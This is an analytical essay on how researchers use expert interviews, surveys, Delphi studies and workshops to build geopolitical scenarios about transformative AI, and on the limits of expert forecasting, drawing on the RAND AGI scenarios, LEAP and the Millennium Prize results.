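# Expert interviews in building geopolitical scenarios for transformative AI, and their limits

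## What expert interviews contribute to AI scenarios

Expert interviews are one of the main sources for scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and world politics. A researcher interviews a specialist, usually for about an hour, about how the technology might develop and which states, companies or groups might gain or lose from it. After several interviews, the researcher compares notes, picks out the influences that seem to matter most, and describes possible futures that governments can use for planning. Researchers rely on interviews because there is no past case of machines that can do whatever the human mind can do, whereas historians can study how railways or nuclear weapons changed the balance of power.

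A well-documented example is *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, which Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation. They interviewed 26 people and published their full interview script.

### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Researchers often put a number on this, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods. For example, AI would count as transformative if it made economic growth ten times faster. Without such a number, the term is imprecise.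 *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares Karnofsky's definition with three others and finds all four somewhat ambiguous. Even a definition that names the industrial revolution doesn't specify what makes a change comparable to it.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do the intellectual tasks humans can do, but studies differ on how many of those tasks it must be able to do. Pavel and colleagues define it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. RAND Europe (2025) requires only that it match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A system that writes software, drafts contracts and keeps accounts better than people do, but negotiates badly, could count as AGI under the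 RAND Europe and CNAS definitions but not under Pavel and colleagues' definition.

How people define AGI changes the advice they give. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended on what they took AGI to be. AGI could also exist for years without transforming anything. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. They note that electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, but that software can spread far faster.

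A *forecast* states how likely an event is or when it will happen, so that someone can later score it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median answer gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at every task. The same survey asked about the full automation of labour, and there the median was 2116. (Pavel and colleagues quote the 2047 figure as the date for machines "automating all human tasks", wording that fits the question about labour rather better.)

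A *scenario* describes a possible future so that people can test plans against it. The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In one, Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028, models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best proprietary ones, and China becomes the leading AI supplier outside the United States and Europe. GO-Science placed likelihoods outside the scope of the work and gave none of the scenarios a probability.

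Scenarios are built from *factors*, which are things that people think influence how AI and world politics develop, such as the number of actors able to build AGI. GO-Science calls factors "drivers" in its manual for this kind of work, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), and has participants map them by importance and certainty. Factors that are important and fairly certain need action now. A factor that is very important and very uncertain is a *critical uncertainty*, and scenario writers use it to distinguish one future from another. In all five of GO-Science's AI scenarios, for instance, capabilities keep growing, but the speed of that growth is a critical uncertainty, as are access to models, security, adoption, the displacement of workers and cooperation between nations.

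### Why an improbable scenario can be useful

A detailed scenario is almost always improbable. When GO-Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, it used five critical uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, had experts vote on the remaining 13, and kept five. If those 13 were equally likely and nothing else could happen, each would have a chance of under 8 percent, and adding specific dates or crises would lower it further.

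A scenario can still be a useful test despite this. A ministry that plans to buy all its AI from American firms can ask how the plan would fare in Open Frontier, notice that it has no fallback supplier, and find one, whether or not Open Frontier ever comes about. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where officers prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether the contingency is plausible, whether it would be consequential, and whether it requires preparation. Pavel and colleagues similarly argue that even a small chance of enormous harm can require a response. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned in 1962 that planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable and then stop thinking about it.

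The argument does require a rough idea of probability, though a much cruder one than a forecast supplies. If a precaution costs *C* and would wholly avert a loss *L*, it pays for itself on average when the probability of the loss exceeds *C*/*L*. When the loss is a thousand times the cost, a planner only has to believe that the probability is above 0.1 percent, and the decision is the same at 2 percent as at 20. But a planner with eight alarming scenarios and the money to prepare for two must judge which are likelier, and scenarios without likelihoods don't help with that.

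Some researchers combine scenarios with probability forecasts. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, developed two AI scenarios through expert interviews and several rounds of feedback on the drafts. It then posted questions about milestones in each scenario on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, so that people could estimate the probability of individual milestones even though neither scenario had an overall probability.

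### Interviews beside other ways of asking experts

Researchers can use several methods to ask experts about the future, and the most useful way to distinguish these methods is by what each one produces.

Expert interviews give scenario writers the reasons behind a forecast. Most interviews in this field are semi-structured: the interviewer has a fixed list of questions but may reorder them, skip some or follow up on an answer. So when an expert expects only a few states to have AGI, the interviewer can ask why. The expert might reply that training such a system takes enormous computing power, that export controls on chips keep this power scarce, and that a training method needing much less of it would overturn the forecast. Pavel and colleagues reason similarly when they explain why the number of AGI developers matters. From the expert's answer, scenario writers can add computing power and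 export controls to their list of factors, and treat the new training method as a point where one scenario could branch off from another. An interview cannot show how many other specialists would agree.

To learn how opinion is distributed across a field, a researcher needs a survey, which puts the same questions to many people. The medians of 2047 and 2116 are survey results, so they are informative about opinion in the field but explain very little about why any one respondent chose a date.

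Expert elicitation is a more formal way than interviewing to obtain experts' judgements, usually as probabilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, specialists and experienced forecasters estimated the risks from AI and debated them for months, but still disagreed substantially at the end. A planner using the *C*/*L* rule needs such estimates, and ordinary interviews seldom produce ones that can be compared across experts.

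A Delphi study consists of several rounds of anonymous questionnaires, in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. In GO-Science's version, 12 to 16 experts each name about ten issues, then choose the ten most important from the pooled list, then rank the leading ones. The result is a group view that its members have had a chance to reconsider. A "Policy Delphi" is a variant that maps disagreement instead of trying to settle it. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used one to study European AI regulation. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 answered and only 12 took part in both rounds, and the second questionnaire referred to the first round's results only in general terms. The results therefore show where opinion stood, rather than how experts revised their views in light of one another's. The panel tended to regard the policies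 it most wanted, such as more participation by citizens, as less likely to happen.

Workshop participants create the scenario stories together. GO-Science allows four to five hours for a group of at least eight to twelve people to choose the axes, describe life in each future and name it. The Canadian think tank CIGI based its *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day workshop it held in spring 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office and participants from government, academia and business. In a workshop, an economist can object to an engineer's assumption on the spot, but afterwards it can be hard to tell whose reasoning shaped the story or who agreed out of politeness.

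### From research question to published scenario

No single procedure is standard, and GO-Science warns against treating the work as a formula. A full project built on its toolkit nevertheless runs roughly like this:

1. Fix the research question: the subject, its boundaries and how far ahead to look, typically ten to twenty years or more.
2. Interview experts and decision-makers, or run a Delphi, and write up the main themes.
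3. Search research, news and other sources for signs of change, either alongside the interviews or after them, when their themes can suggest where to look.
4. List the factors and sort them by importance and certainty.
5. Turn the critical uncertainties into axes, each running between two opposite outcomes, and choose the axes that matter most, often two.
6. Describe the world that each combination of outcomes would produce.
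7. Write and publish the scenarios, then test policies against them.

Step 2 here uses interviews to find factors. GO-Science recommends open questions, such as what the interviewee would want to learn from a time-traveller who already knew the outcome. This is an indirect way to ask for a critical uncertainty.

Researchers also interview experts after step 6 to test draft scenarios. An expert who reads that export controls have held back a rival's AI programme for a decade can point out that restricted goods would probably get through, and the researchers can then change the story or state openly that they assume the controls hold. These interviews are more concrete than ones about factors in general, but also narrower, because they focus on what is already in the draft.

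The remaining use of interviews is more about influence than evidence. GO-Science observes that futures work has its effect when decision-makers take part in it rather than receive a report at the end, so it suggests interviewing them early. A minister who has raised worries in an interview has some stake in the result. But people invited because their support matters are not necessarily those who know most, so readers of a scenario study should want to know which of these purposes its interviews served.

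### The RAND study of 2025

Pavel and colleagues used their interviews mainly to test drafts, and also to collect further ideas. They wanted policymakers to grasp how much the arrival of AGI could matter for geopolitics, to consider a wider range of futures, and to have some specific, plausible ones to prepare for. They assumed that AGI is possible and will be transformative, and asked what the transformation might look like, not whether AGI will come. They were interested in the consequences of very capable AI, and said in a footnote that defining AGI was not their focus.

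Pavel and colleagues drew on *assumption-based planning*, a method RAND researchers set out in 1993. The planner lists the assumptions under a plan, works out which of them could fail, and picks "signposts", events that would give early warning of the failure. Pavel and colleagues adapted this to scenarios by listing, after each one, what would have to be true for it to happen. Their most favourable future for the United States, for example, depends on the assumption that a technical lead in AI brings geopolitical advantage, and they concede that a country following close behind might do just as well. Listing the assumptions is probably the most useful part of the study, because a reader who finds a scenario far-fetched can check which assumption makes it so.

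They also prioritized impact over probability when choosing scenarios, and included what they call tail risks, unlikely events with very large effects. They place that choice within RAND's work on decisions under "deep uncertainty", where planners cannot agree on the odds. Because they chose scenarios this way, the fact that several of the eight are grim does not show that a grim outcome is likely, and the authors state that the scenarios are not predictions.

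The team first reviewed the literature, searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "geopolitics and AI" and "AI forecasting". Because they found little theory on the subject, they also read statements by companies, independent journalists and technologists. They drafted scenarios, four by their own count, before holding the 26 semi-structured interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They kept reading during the interviews, then revised the drafts into the eight published scenarios.

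The interviews came after the first drafts, so the experts were responding to futures that the researchers had already imagined. The drafts sorted futures by whether humanity succeeds or fails in governing AGI, while the published scenarios are sorted by how many actors develop it and who gains power as a result. Pavel and colleagues attribute this change to the interviews together with their reading. One draft, The Corked Bottle, in which fear of the risks halts AGI development, stayed in the final set under the same name. They describe the final set as the futures that interviewees paid most attention to and considered most impactful, but some of that attention must have come from the drafts themselves. The interviewers asked what other scenarios policymakers should consider only after presenting their own, so the study cannot show which futures these 26 people would have described without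 seeing the drafts. The team had worked in much the same way two years earlier, when Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, gave experts a set of scenarios about who controls AI development and invited them to criticize it.

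## What an expert's answer is evidence of

An expert who tells an interviewer that a draft scenario is unrealistic may know something the researchers don't, or may have a theory about how states behave. The remark may also be a guess about the future, a wish, or something the expert heard at a conference. Interviewers tend to record all of these as "interviewee doubts scenario 3", although researchers need to check each in a different way.

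### Five kinds of testimony

Interviewees sometimes *report facts that are not public*. For example, an engineer might say that an unreleased model at their company is much better at mathematics than anything on sale. This is ordinary witness testimony, so the interviewer can ask what the engineer actually saw and then look for a second witness.

A *causal account* explains how one thing leads to another, such as how export controls could limit the number of AGI developers by keeping chips scarce. Researchers can examine each step now, for example by checking how much smuggling occurred under earlier controls.

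A *forecast* is harder to check because nobody can score it until the date arrives. Until then, its weight as evidence depends on how well the speaker, or people like the speaker, have forecast before.

A *preference* is a view about what ought to happen. It is poor evidence about AI but can be good evidence about politics, because a former official's wishes may resemble those of current officials.

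Finally, much of what experts say *repeats what their colleagues say*. This tells researchers which ideas are current in a field, but if ten interviewees took an idea from the same talk, they count as one source for it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that every forecast it asked for was related to which conference they attended. People at the conference on human-level AI expected faster progress and were less uncertain about it. They may have persuaded one another, or people who already held that view may have chosen that conference.

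One sentence can be several of these things at once. For example, an interviewee might say "centralization will decide the outcome", meaning that it matters most whether very few actors develop AGI. The RAND study contains a similar idea. Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarizes one of its scenarios as centralized development that might empower the United States, and another as decentralized development that could empower its rivals, especially China. The interviewee may simply be repeating what they read in that study. They may also be giving a causal account, in which a leader whom nobody can copy keeps the advantage, or forecasting that centralization will outweigh all other factors. The sentence is partly a preference if they would like the government to merge the leading companies' AGI projects, and it is based partly on an unpublished fact if they have seen plans for such a merger.

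A follow-up question will often settle the matter. Here are some made-up examples:

| Statement | Possible readings | A question that helps |
|---|---|---|
| "The labs are further ahead than people think." | Unpublished fact, or a rumour | What have you seen yourself? |
| "China will catch up once it makes its own chips." | Causal account and forecast | Could it catch up without them? |
| "No government will let a company keep AGI to itself." | Forecast, or a preference | Would you object if one did? |
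| "Everyone serious expects it before 2030." | Repetition, perhaps also a forecast | What date would you give, and why? |

Conditional forecasts are easy to mistake for causal claims. Suppose an expert says that if Washington lifts its export controls, China will probably have AGI within five years. The expert may mean that lifting the controls would speed China up. But Washington might also lift them because China had already learned to do without American chips, in which case the forecast could be true even if the controls make no difference. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same point about elections and the economy.

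Researchers sometimes mistake what an expert's answer is evidence of. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, collects forecasts from 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. This is an expected share of votes, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute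 revised the report after readers pointed out the error.

### The argument for interviewing

The reasoning behind expert interviews about AGI and world politics goes roughly like this:

1. No past case is close enough to extrapolate from.
2. Specialists know relevant things that nobody has written down.
3. They can report those things in an interview.
4. What they report tracks the factors that will matter.

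If all of this is true, interviewing specialists is a sensible way to find factors for scenarios. None of it is obviously true.

The claim about past cases is weaker for technology than for politics, because technology offers plenty of trends to extrapolate from. Sarma and colleagues hold that trends in computing power have real predictive value, and that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have been fairly regular. But extrapolation works only while the process behind the trend stays the same. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution between September 2025 and the end of 2027 was 1 − e^(−2.3/25), or about 9 percent. In the autumn of 2026, two were solved within eleven weeks,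 both with AI. Moreover, scenario writers mostly ask about politics, and a planner cannot use trends in computing power to predict what a government will do when it learns that a rival is close to AGI.

How one of those two problems was solved seems to show that specialists know things that aren't written down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training a new model on August 28, 2026, and by September 1 its researchers had seen a step change in performance. The public learned of this on September 8. A critic may still doubt that such knowledge adds much in general. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that hard-to-quantify judgment matters less in forecasting than its author used to think, since AI systems now come close to skilled human forecasters by working through base rates and documents. But those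 systems answer questions on topics with a rich public record, such as elections and the Pope's travel schedule. Before September 8, they could not have learned about the new model from any document on the internet. This supports interviewing experts to learn private facts, but it gives much weaker support for spending an hour asking a senior diplomat about their general feel for politics.

It is more doubtful that specialists can report what they know. OpenAI's researchers would very probably not have described an unreleased model to an outside interviewer. A rumour about other people's work did leak that week. OpenAI heard that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and later traced the rumour to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had actually solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. An interviewer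 who heard the rumour would have recorded a false claim that was still a good sign of where mathematics was going.

People also have trouble reporting their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they talked about its quality and nobody gave its position as a reason. An expert who explains a forecast may likewise be composing the explanation on the spot. This is less damaging for scenario writers than it sounds, because they want a mechanism that could operate in the world. They can check whether export controls limit the number of AGI developers even if the expert's belief came from somewhere else.

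The remaining claim is that what specialists report tracks the factors that will matter. Lists of factors are hard to score, so most of the evidence comes from forecasts, which are easier to score.

### The record of political experts

The best-known test is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From the 1980s to 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question asked how likely something such as economic growth or political freedom was to increase, decrease, or stay about the same. Tetlock checked whether outcomes that experts considered, say, 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time, and whether experts gave higher probabilities to outcomes that happened than to those that didn't.

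On average, the experts did better than undergraduates and about as well as someone who gives each outcome a probability of one third, but clearly worse than simple statistical rules that extend recent trends. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. Having a doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made almost no difference to accuracy. The finding about classified information counts against interviewing, since access to it is one of the better reasons to interview a former official.

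How people thought did make a difference. Tetlock, borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, called experts who explained events with a single grand theory hedgehogs, and those who combined several ideas and doubted all of them foxes. The hedgehogs forecast worse, and they did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty, the kind that scenario interviewers ask. They are probably also more quotable, because a confident expert with one theory gives the interviewer a clear factor and a clear story, whereas a fox gives several and half retracts them.

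Later work found that some people forecast politics well. *Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and most of them were in the top 2 percent of a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. But scenarios about AGI often look ten or twenty years ahead, and results over 300 days are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast that far.

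### The record of AI experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a more direct test. In it, 169 specialists and superforecasters debated the gravest risks to humanity and made forecasts between June and October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but participants also answered shorter-term questions, and the answers to 38 of these were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

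So professional knowledge of a subject gave no overall advantage, at least over unusually good generalists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts).

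The same error continued after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that it would have worked well to assume that whatever these leaders expected in six months would take between six and 18 months. This is some evidence against the usual advice to discount people with a financial interest. Leaders of AI companies want investors to expect rapid progress, but they also see models before anyone else does. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues had emphasized that the median LEAP expert expected much slower progress than the company leaders did.

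An error that most experts share is more serious for scenario writers than a large but random one. If some experts overestimate the pace of AI progress and others underestimate it, a writer who interviews enough of them will hear about both kinds of future. If nearly all of them underestimate it, more interviews mostly make the writer more confident in the same wrong forecast.

The experts in LEAP disagreed a lot. Murphy and colleagues attributed 51 percent of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and 49 percent to each expert's own uncertainty. They found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Experts therefore disagree within each profession, and a researcher who interviews one economist and one engineer can't assume that they represent two camps.

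### The Millennium Prize question

Experts disagreed widely on one LEAP question, which the median alone does not show. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, 277 experts gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median of 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81 percent or more and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

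What the question described, in its ordinary meaning, happened within a year. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium problem asks whether a smoothly moving fluid can ever reach infinite speed. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

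LEAP's formal rules are stricter than the ordinary meaning. They require a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial AI assistance. The assistance counts as substantial only if a majority of five mathematicians judge that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem three days later as "apparently" settled and the institute's evaluation as deliberately unhurried. In December, the institute welcomed a formally verified proof of a second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), and again defended taking its time. The institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication before it awards a prize. Many pessimistic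 panelists thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, although the LEAP question requires a report of a solution, not the award of a prize.

How much the AI contributed is also debatable. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and notes that its strategy is close to one by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that, in earlier work, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make a fluid blow up, but only with an outside force that wasn't smooth enough to satisfy the official problem. Scientific American raised a different doubt, that many experts imagine the problem without any outside force, but it accepted that OpenAI's proof solves the problem as officially written.

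Suppose the question resolves as "yes". A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. For 2040, a panelist who said 81 percent scores 0.04 and one who said 30 percent scores 0.49. These scores are far apart, but they rest on a single event. By Bayes' rule, a reader who had trusted the two panelists equally should now trust the optimist only 2.7 times as much as the pessimist (81/30). For 2027, the median expert's forecast of 10 percent scores a poor 0.81. The historical rate of solutions implied almost exactly the same probability, so these experts seem to have added very little to a calculation that needs no expertise.

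We can learn more from the panelists' written reasons than from their numerical forecasts. Optimists frequently cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in January 2025 that his company and its partners might solve one of the problems (it turned out to be Navier–Stokes) in about 18 months. One skeptic quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. The forecasts rested partly on repeating other people's public remarks. The 18-month estimate turned out to be roughly right, but DeepMind and its partners were not the ones who solved the problem.

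Some of the causal accounts also matched events poorly. Optimists suggested that Navier–Stokes might suit AI-assisted numerical exploration, but the successful strategy grew out of techniques that Martínez-Zoroa had developed without relying on computers. One pessimistic expert in the field thought that AI could apply known techniques but couldn't do creative mathematics, and expected only easy results from it. Because the proof closely followed an existing strategy, this expert may have been partly right about AI's abilities, but wrongly assumed that extending known techniques couldn't solve a problem of this size.

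Optimists tended to read "substantially assist" broadly and pessimists narrowly, which explains part of the gap between 30 and 81 percent. A questionnaire's numbers combine this difference in interpretation with actual disagreement about AI, but an interviewer can ask people what they take the words to mean.

### How fast answers age

Even a good answer may soon be out of date. A specialist might tell an interviewer in March to expect AGI around 2035, then change the date to 2030 when a new model comes out in June. A study published in September could report the interview accurately and still present a view the specialist no longer holds.

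Real shifts in expert opinion can be larger than that. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two large surveys of AI researchers only a year apart.

LEAP allows a better comparison because it surveys the same people more than once. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technologies, where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rating among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. By contrast, the same experts' year-end forecast for a specific measurement was nearly reached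 before the survey closed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the longest software tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

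Some parts of an interview go out of date faster than others. Dates and capability levels can be outdated within weeks, and an unpublished fact loses its value once it is published or a newer model makes it irrelevant. A causal account remains useful until one of its steps no longer holds. If an expert said in 2025 that a small number of AGI developers would favour the United States, the argument is still worth considering in late 2026, as long as computing power is still scarce enough to keep the number small.

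Giving the month of the interviews helps readers, since a report may appear long after them. Interviewers can also ask experts what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers of this sort for governments, such as AI that completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. If an expert names a trigger in advance, researchers can use it later to tell whether the answer still holds.

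### Can poor forecasters name the right factors?

Researchers who interview experts often reply that they want to know what matters rather than get forecasts. An expert might be good at judging what matters but bad at estimating dates and probabilities.

There are reasons to doubt that experts are better at identifying important factors than at forecasting. To say that the number of AGI developers matters is already to predict that futures with two developers will differ from futures with twenty. The theory that produces an expert's bad forecasts also produces the expert's list of factors, so an expert who explains everything by chips will list chips. Errors that experts share also affect their lists. If most specialists expect slow progress, few will have thought about what becomes important when progress is fast, such as whether a cabinet can make decisions within days.

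A forecaster, however, must not only know the factors but also judge how strong each one is, when it will act and how it will combine with the rest, and one bad mistake can spoil the forecast. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* describes failures of this sort in American foreign policy. Before shocks such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly didn't plan for the worst outcomes those forces might produce. An interview with them might have produced a reasonable list of factors and a poor forecast.

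Individual mistakes also do less harm to a list of factors than to a forecast. A pointless factor wastes some time in a workshop, and one interviewee is enough to supply a good one. If each expert has a 10 percent chance of mentioning some important factor, and they think independently, the chance that all 26 miss it is 0.9^26, or about 6 percent. But if the 26 have talked and read one another so much that they amount to five independent experts, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or 59 percent.

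The defence of interviews therefore holds for listing factors, provided that the interviewees don't all share the same blind spot, but it doesn't hold for ranking those factors. Picking the critical uncertainties requires judging how much each factor will matter and how uncertain it is, and experts have often got these judgments wrong. Researchers have good reason to accept factors from almost any well-informed interviewee, but to be as wary of that person's ranking as of their date for AGI.

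## Who is interviewed and who is missing

Researchers have to decide who counts as well informed, find those people and persuade them to talk. Each step can leave out some experts, along with factors that only they would have named.

### Three tests of expertise

A test of *credentials* looks at what someone has studied, published or worked on. A test of *track record* looks at how often the person has been right. A test of *access* looks at whether the person takes part in the decisions that the scenarios describe, or used to. The tests often disagree:

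| Possible interviewee | Credentials | Track record | Access to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory engineer who knows no diplomacy | Strong on AI, none on politics | Seldom scored | Some inside the company, none in government |
| China scholar who knows no machine learning | Strong on Chinese politics, none on AI | Past predictions about Beijing, if anyone checks them | Usually none, but may know officials |
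| Well-known commentator | Often thin | Many public claims, few precise enough to score | Indirect, through readers in government |
| Former official | Experience more than research | Decisions on record, but few forecasts | Real, but out of date |

Researchers who chose interviewees strictly by track record would have almost nobody to interview. Sarma and colleagues point out that no expert has a record of predicting AGI, and they cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline forecasts in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They also find no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

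Interviewing people with access to policymaking is useful even when they are wrong, because an official's mistake can become policy. While advising the White House on AI, Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and by now "effectively proven wrong", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Even if his view of when AGI will arrive is unreliable, anyone writing a scenario about how Washington reacts to AGI needs to know that some of the people advising on the response may not believe in it.

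Who counts as an expert depends on what the researcher wants to learn. An engineer can describe what unreleased models do, a China scholar can explain what Beijing seems to want, a former official can describe how a cabinet handles a surprise, and a commentator can report which arguments politicians are hearing. A project about AGI and world politics needs all four, but it should give the engineer's opinion about a war over Taiwan no more weight than an informed layperson's.

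### How researchers find interviewees

A *sampling frame* is the list or search from which researchers draw the people they invite. Surveys of AI researchers can use lists of people who have published at leading conferences. No such list exists for people who understand both AI and world politics, so interviewers usually find them in one of three other ways. Each has its own *selection effect*, a difference between the people interviewed and all relevant specialists that changes the result.

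In *purposive sampling*, researchers choose people for what they are likely to know, for example two chip engineers and two lawyers who work on export controls. This fills gaps the researchers already know about, but a team that thinks chips are the deciding factor will invite chip specialists, who will probably agree.

*Snowball sampling* means asking each interviewee to suggest others. It reaches officials and engineers with no public profile, and people are more likely to accept when a colleague introduces them. But interviewees tend to recommend people they know and respect, so a sample that starts in a Washington think tank may include no one from outside the city.

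Researchers who sample *by prominence* invite the best-known people. This is quick, and politicians probably read the same people. But people with bold, simple views tend to become better known. Tetlock found that the political experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. People who are well known for writing about AGI have also, almost by definition, decided that it is worth writing about.

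### RAND's sample

Pavel and colleagues invited prominent commentators on geopolitics, technology and AI, especially writers who had analysed all three together. Their interview script allows for experts in AI policy, technical AI, and grand strategy and geopolitics, but they don't report how many of the 26 interviewees belonged to each group. They had promised confidentiality, so they couldn't name the interviewees, but they could have given totals. Their methods section also doesn't give the number of invitations or refusals, so readers can't tell whether 26 people accepted out of 30 or out of 200.

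They acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI experts, so the scenarios may reflect the technical side of AI more than other influences. The scenarios may also share any blind spots the experts had about what is important. They add that the set of scenarios is not comprehensive and that its assumptions may prove false.

The team searched for people who write about both AI and geopolitics, yet found mostly AI experts. Perhaps most people who write about both subjects started in AI. Or perhaps the team invited plenty of diplomats and historians, who declined more often than AI experts did. The first problem calls for a wider search and the second for more persuasion. A count of invitations by field would help show which explanation is right.

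### What unequal acceptance does

Suppose that 30 percent of specialists think AGI will decide which country leads the world. They are keen to discuss it, and 40 percent of them accept an invitation to be interviewed. The rest find the subject speculative, and only 10 percent accept. If researchers invite 1,000 specialists, they get 300 × 0.4 = 120 interviews with people who hold the view and 700 × 0.1 = 70 with people who don't. People who hold the view then make up 120/190, or 63 percent, of the interviewees. In a study of 26 people that is about 16, so the researchers could truthfully report that most of their interviewees held a view that only 30 percent of specialists share.

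Only the ratio of the acceptance rates matters, so rates of 80 and 20 percent would give the same result. The odds that a specialist holds the view are 3 to 7, and because believers accept four times as often, the odds among interviewees are 12 to 7, or 63 percent. More interviews would only bring the share of believers closer to 63 percent. If believers are also twice as likely to be famous enough to receive an invitation, the odds double to 24 to 7, or 77 percent.

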